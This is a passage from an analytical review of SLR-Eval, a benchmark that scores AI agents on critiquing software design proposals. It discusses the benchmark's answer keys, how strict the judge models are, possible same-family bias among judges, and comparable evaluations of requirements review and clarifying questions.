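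The obvious alternative is to have experienced maintainers review the first draft alone for a fixed time, using the agent's instructions. But memory is also a problem for people, because anyone who knows the Kubernetes scheduler well enough to review the 2025 proposal probably knows how gang scheduling turned out.

It would be better to ask a few maintainers to review a new proposal privately on the day it appears, before they read anyone else's comments, and to score their reviews once the thread has finished. This would take busy people several hours, but even ten reviews would give a rough idea of what a score of 0.447 means. Without them, the scores are more useful for comparing agents with each other than with people.

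### Good answers outside the key

A valid criticism outside the answer key can no longer lower an agent's score, as it could in SpecBench, but it doesn't raise it either. Two agents that each match ten criteria get similar scores even if one's remaining ten criticisms are excellent and the other's are nonsense, a difference that would matter a great deal to a maintainer who had to read both lists.

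Revisions can fare worse, because the judges may count a sound alternative as a contradiction. In the gang scheduling task, an agent could lose credit for recommending labels even if it also answered one of the reviewers' complaints about them by working out how to report labels that matched no group.

Hamblin and colleagues' figures put a limit on the harm from these penalties. Removing the penalty for contradictions raises the agents' scores by 0.026 to 0.082. If every contradicting answer were as good as the reviewers' decision and deserved full credit, the increase would double, to at most about 0.16. Some of those answers are surely wrong, so the true figure must be lower. There is no such limit for good alternatives that scored 0.

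The scoring is defensible where a project has a firm convention, because agents are instructed to give the most likely revision and a project's history often shows which solution its maintainers prefer. This defence is less convincing if the maintainers were divided and could easily have chosen differently.

Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble, even though their tests give a definite pass or fail. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks examined, the tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task hadn't specified. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. *Engineering Reliable Coding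 Agents* (2026) puts the known flawed tasks at about 82 of the 500, or 16.4%.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the problem partly to the source material. Developers write issues and pull requests to work with each other, and the description, code and tests together don't always make a fair test for someone else.

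RFC threads come from the same kind of collaboration. Two researchers checked whether the discussion supported each SLR-Eval criterion, whereas OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests would reject a correct answer. Hamblin and colleagues report no equivalent of that second check, but they could do one by asking maintainers to judge a sample of the revisions that scored 0 or −1.

### Only accepted proposals

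SLR-Eval, like SpecBench, uses only accepted proposals that drew substantial discussion, so its answer keys rarely include a flaw serious enough to reject the proposal outright.

This is a large omission for React, whose maintainers turn down most outside proposals. Much of their skill lies in recognising that an attractive idea doesn't fit the rest of the library, and SLR-Eval's React tasks leave out the proposals that show this skill most clearly.

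The selection also means that an agent in this benchmark will always be right to assume that a draft is basically sound and needs only local repairs. The instructions encourage this assumption by asking for a concrete change to the document for every deficiency. An agent that recommended abandoning the proposal would be unlikely to match any revision criterion, and the judges might count its answer as a contradiction.

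Accepted proposals are a practical starting point because they are more likely to have agreed revisions, which the benchmark needs for half of its score. Rejections are also harder to interpret. A proposal may fail because the design is bad, because the author lost interest, or because nobody had time to review it.

Some projects do record why they reject proposals. The Python Steering Council formally rejects some PEPs, and a Rust team member can move to close an RFC only if the thread contains an argument for closing it. Researchers could ask an agent whether each design should go ahead, then count the rejected designs it approves and the accepted ones it opposes. They would need both kinds of proposal, because an agent that objected to everything would look perceptive if tested only on rejected ones.

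The requirement for substantial discussion also tends to select designs that are likely to be well known, so models may have seen more about them in training. Less-discussed proposals might test independent judgement better, but their short threads would provide poor answer keys.

### How the judges compare with people

To check the judging, Hamblin and colleagues took 28 agent responses to 14 tasks, two from each project. Two human reviewers independently decided whether each response satisfied each criterion, without knowing which agent had written it. This gave 852 decisions to compare with those of the three judge models.

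The two people agreed on 89.6% of the decisions. The panel's combined verdict agreed with one of them on 92.4% and with the other on 89.7%, so it agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. Much of that agreement was easy to reach, because most responses clearly fail most criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 between the two people, and 0.80 and 0.74 between the panel and each of them.

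The panel was stricter than both people. It marked 22.4% of the criteria as satisfied, compared with 27.7% and 32.3% for the human reviewers. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| Human reviewers' decision | Criteria | Panel gave credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both gave credit | 211 | 179 |
| They disagreed | 89 | 12 |
| Neither gave credit | 552 | 0 |

The panel never gave credit where both human reviewers refused it, but it refused credit on 15% of the criteria that both considered satisfied. By the reviewers' standards, the agents in this sample satisfied between 24% and 44% more criteria than the panel credited. The published scores are therefore probably somewhat low.

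Other researchers have seen the same tendency. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of GPT-family, Claude and Gemini models to grade medical answers, and the jury was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers calibrated the jury with 300 expert scores. Hamblin and colleagues could make a similar correction with their 852 decisions.

The panel's strictness matters less for comparing agents if it is equally strict with all of them. The researchers used each human reviewer's labels to score the two agents' responses on 14 tasks. The panel ranked the agents in the same order as one reviewer's labels did on 12 of those tasks, and in the same order as the other's on 11. Mistakes on single tasks should partly cancel out over 58 tasks.

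The check has two gaps. The human reviewers could mark a criterion only as satisfied or not satisfied, so they didn't test whether the panel recognises contradictions correctly, and contradictions are the only answers that lose credit. They also worked from the answer key, as the judges do, so their agreement shows that the panel applies the key much as people would, but not whether the key is right.

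### Models from the same families

The same three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, drafted the criteria, weighted them, judged the answers and supplied most of the agents. Opus 5.5, which ranked first, gave three of the nine verdicts on its own answers.

Hamblin and colleagues had good reason to choose a mixed panel. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge and showed less bias towards its members' own families. Opus's own verdict can't earn it credit without at least two verdicts from the other judges. Some bias may remain, however, and the Grok and DeepSeek models have no judge from their own families on the panel.

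Rescoring each agent without the judge from its own family would be an easy check for favouritism, since the researchers saved all nine verdicts. They report four other ways of rescoring but not this one.

The overlap at the drafting stage is harder to undo. The two researchers who checked the draft criteria could change or drop them, but could not add an objection that all three models had missed. If language models tend to miss certain kinds of objection when reading a thread, the key will contain too few of them, and agents that also miss them will not be penalized.

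### Stable rankings

Different scoring rules barely change the order of the agents. Hamblin and colleagues compared the original ranking with four alternatives:

| Change to the scoring | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No penalty for contradictions | 0.985 |
| Every criterion has equal weight | 0.993 |
| Average of the nine verdicts instead of the median | 0.997 |
| Equal weights within each group | 0.998 |

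With 23 agents, the correlation would be 0.985 if one agent rose five places and the five it passed each fell by one. So the penalty can change a particular agent's rank a good deal, while the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. The small effect of the weights is useful to know because three language models chose nearly all of them.

High correlations are also fairly easy to get when the scores range from 0.043 to 0.447, since no reasonable weighting would put the weakest agents near the top. All four alternatives use the same criteria and verdicts, so comparing them can't reveal errors caused by memory, missing objections or biased judges.

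### What changed after SpecBench

Hamblin and colleagues have made many of the improvements they promised in May. They added the revision task, Python and Linux, more agents and reasoning settings, a third family of judges, more judging trials and finer weights. They also measured agreement between people and models. They dropped the limit on predictions and the three-part matching instead of studying how these affected scores.

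Human review of the answer keys is a partial improvement, because the reviewers were graduate-level researchers instead of the field experts the May version had proposed. LLVM is still missing, as are rejected and abandoned proposals, a human baseline, and an estimate of how many unjudged predictions are valid. The baseline and the estimate would take many hours of maintainers' time, which may be why neither has been done. Rejected proposals with recorded reasons should be easier to add, because the researchers could build answer keys from them in much the same way as before.

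## Other ways to test judgement before code is written

In SLR-Eval, an agent can list any number of mistaken criticisms without penalty, as long as they don't contradict something the reviewers decided. To count such mistakes, researchers need a task in which every possible answer is known to be right or wrong. Several groups have built such tests, but usually by making the task narrower or more artificial than reviewing a whole design.

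### Choosing between proposals

The simplest way to grade an agent's judgement is to compare it with a decision somebody has already made. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark by Miserendino and colleagues, includes "manager tasks" based on freelance job postings. According to *SLR-Eval*, the agent reads the proposals freelancers submitted for a job and picks the best one. Its answer is correct if the real manager picked the same proposal.

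Suppose a job posting reports that an app shows some messages twice. One freelancer proposes hiding the duplicates on the screen, another proposes stopping the server from sending them, and a third proposes rewriting the message list. If the manager hired the second freelancer, the agent's answer is correct only if it picks that proposal, so a program can grade it without a judge model.

RFC threads rarely offer a comparison between worked-out proposals, because a thread normally starts from one draft and the alternatives in it are often just a few sentences long. Choosing between such proposals is part of a maintainer's job, so it is worth testing.

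But an agent can pick the right proposal for a bad reason, such as its length or confident tone. With three proposals, random guessing is right a third of the time. The agent doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the losing proposals, or find faults in the winning one. The manager's choice may also have depended on things that aren't in the text, such as having worked with one of the freelancers before.

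Test builders could turn some RFC disputes into tasks of this kind. In the gang scheduling dispute, for example, the agent could choose between selecting pods by their labels and naming the group in each pod. The answers would be easy to grade, but the agent would be given the question, and noticing the question is often the hard part of a review.

### Checking requirements one at a time

Requirements engineers often write a specification as a list of short statements and check each one against a fixed set of qualities. Experts can record a yes or no for every combination of statement and quality. If a model reports a fault where the experts found none, it has raised a false alarm. SLR-Eval does not score such cases.

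*Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers tested how well Llama 2, now long out of date, could judge individual requirements against the nine qualities that ISO 29148 lists for them. One of the two projects they used was a stopwatch app with ten requirements. At least four people with software engineering backgrounds judged each requirement, and their majority vote became the answer key.

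An answer key can be inconsistent even if it has an answer for every item. One requirement was that users could "manually enter a split time" and see it next to the total. The key marks it as incomplete, ambiguous and impossible to verify. The next requirement was identical except that it was about lap times, yet the key also marks that one as incorrect and badly formed.

The participants found 28 faults among the 90 combinations. Llama 2 reported 50 faults, including 25 of those 28, so it found 89% of the known faults, but half of its reports were false alarms. On the other project, a smart-home system with 63 requirements, it found 74% of the faults, but only about one report in eight was right. Counting only the faults it found would have hidden these false alarms and made it look like a good reviewer.

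Lubos and colleagues then showed the participants the model's verdicts and explanations and asked whether they agreed. For the stopwatch, the number of false alarms fell from 25 to 5. Llama 2 may have pointed out real faults that people had overlooked. But the participants also withdrew every fault that Llama 2 had missed, which suggests that some of them were just deferring to the model.

Researchers who asked maintainers to judge the unmatched criticisms in SLR-Eval would have to guard against the same thing, because a fluent explanation can make a weak objection look valid. They could include some criticisms they knew were wrong and count how many the maintainers accepted.

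*Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off more clearly. It used 13 requirements from a NASA design competition for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three of the researchers, two with decades of experience, checked each requirement separately and then agreed on an answer key. The key is a grid of 117 boxes, about 30 of which mark a fault. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models each filled in the grid 100 times.

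In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and raised false alarms in 11% of the other boxes. GPT-5 found 47% but raised false alarms in 24%. In whole numbers:

| | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 10 | about 10 |
| GPT-5 | about 14 | about 21 |

GPT-5 found four more faults than Opus 4.7, which would put it clearly ahead if false alarms didn't count. But it also raised 11 more false alarms, so an engineer who had to check every report might prefer Opus 4.7. Some of the false alarms may be due to the prompt, which told the models to be critical and thorough.

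Opus 4.7 rarely noticed when a requirement was incorrect, meaning that it misrepresented the need behind it. It typically found one of the nine faults of this kind and raised no false alarms about correctness. SLR-Eval leaves open whether agents that missed reviewers' objections to a proposal's purpose were raising good ones of their own. This study helps with that question because Opus 4.7 hardly raised any objections about correctness.

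Opus 4.7 did even worse on unnecessary requirements, which it missed in all 100 runs. But this is much weaker evidence, because the rates Shefa and colleagues published imply that the key contains only one such requirement.

The share of faults Opus 4.7 found also varied by chance, from 13% to 50% across the repeated runs with the same prompt and requirements. SLR-Eval runs each task only once, so its result on any one proposal could vary as much, though averaging over 58 proposals should even out much of the variation.

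The newer GPT-5.5 found 30% of the faults, fewer than GPT-5. The models did better on 20 requirements that students had written in 20 minutes for a device to fetch books for people in wheelchairs. GPT-5 found 61% of the faults in those requirements, and 97% of its reports were right. Obvious faults in a poor specification are evidently easier to report accurately than a few subtle ones in a good specification, and an experienced RFC author is more likely to write a good one.

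These models had only short descriptions of the project and no code, so they couldn't have detected, for example, a conflict between a requirement and an existing interface. The qualities may also matter less to practising engineers than the studies assume. *ImReq* (2026), which presents a tool for checking and rewriting requirements, cites a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with ISO 29148. The team behind the NASA study has since built its own checker, described in *MARQ* (2026).

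### Recovering missing details

Another way to know the right answer is to introduce the flaw deliberately. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a vague summary of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent gets the summary and the project's code, and it can question a second model that plays the user and has the full issue.

One summary mentioned only that a method failed on byte input in Python 3. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method, and the simulated user replied that it was `Header.fromstring`. The original issue serves as the answer key, and the project's tests show whether the agent's fix works. An RFC thread allows neither check, because the agent has no one to question and nobody builds the design it recommends.

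Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full issues. However, the instructions in this experiment told agents that details were missing and that they should ask for them.

In a separate experiment, agents received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide for themselves whether to ask. These are the results when the prompt strongly encouraged questions:

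| | Summaries it didn't ask about | Full issues it asked about needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Llama overlooked the fewest incomplete issues of the six models tested, but only because it asked about nearly every issue. Without the second column, it would look like the best model at spotting incomplete issues. All six models are now old, but counting only the issues a model overlooks could be misleading for any model.

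The summaries also differ from real vague issues, which contain more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test agents on real ones because nobody had written verified, complete versions to use as a reference.

For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students made smaller cuts by hand, deleting one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. They then wrote a question and answer to restore each detail. The researchers illustrate the kind of ambiguity they had in mind with a problem that requires "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

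When one detail was missing, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the right question 30% of the time. When two were missing, no model asked both questions more than 8% of the time. The study appeared in July 2026, but the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

Its main score gives more credit for asking the right questions early:

score = Σ h / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest possible sum

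Here i is the position of a question, and h is 1 if the question recovers a new missing detail and 0 otherwise. If two details are missing, an agent that asks a useless question and then a useful one scores 0.63 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.39. An agent that asks one useful question and stops scores a perfect 1, because the highest possible sum is calculated only for the number of questions asked. A second score penalises asking too few or too many questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average on both, 0.30 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

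Deleting a detail doesn't always create a real gap. One of the published failures concerns a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The students deleted the statement that the stack is never empty when a card is removed, but a careful reader could work this out from the numbers. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, although the text still gave the number of cards. This was a reading mistake that the model should have avoided without needing to ask a clarifying question.

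Later work with this benchmark focuses more on false alarms. *CONTRA* (2026) uses the 419 incomplete problems and 80 complete ones from the same benchmark, and any question about a complete problem lowers the precision score.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) kept 163 GitHub requests as people had written them instead of planting gaps. They looked for details that the eventual code change depended on but the request didn't fully specify. In one request, someone reported that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, removed spaces at the ends of values when importing tab-separated files, even when the user had turned trimming off. The answer key adds that the fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files.

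GPT-5.4 drafted this key from the request, the discussion, the developers' code and the tests, and two of the researchers checked it. Like an RFC answer key, it depends on what people did later. A detail that comes only from the developers' code may be one of several reasonable choices rather than something the request required.

The agents produced working changes in 31.5% of runs on average, and the best combination of agent and model reached 49.7%. Failure to recover unstated requirements was the most common problem for most combinations, affecting 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. A judge model assigned these causes, and its labels matched human judgements in 46 of 50 cases. It assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. An agent that misunderstood the request and also wrote faulty code would count only as a requirements failure, so the figures probably understate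 coding problems.

The table compares these tests with SLR-Eval. A flaw is natural if nobody added it for the test.

| Test | Source of the task | Flaw | Answer key | Do false alarms count? | Codebase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLR-Eval | RFC drafts | Natural | What reviewers raised and settled | Only contradictions | Yes |
| SWE-Lancer manager tasks | Freelance job postings | Natural | One manager's choice | No criticisms to grade | Yes |
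| Lubos and colleagues | Requirements for two projects | Natural | Every requirement, nine qualities | Yes | No |
| Shefa and colleagues | Design contest and class exercise | Natural | Every requirement, seven qualities | Yes | No |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | GitHub issues | Planted | The full original issue | Yes, in one experiment | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Programming problems | Planted | Every deleted detail | Yes, as wasted questions | No |
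| Zhou and colleagues | GitHub issues | Natural | Details inferred from the later change | No | Yes |
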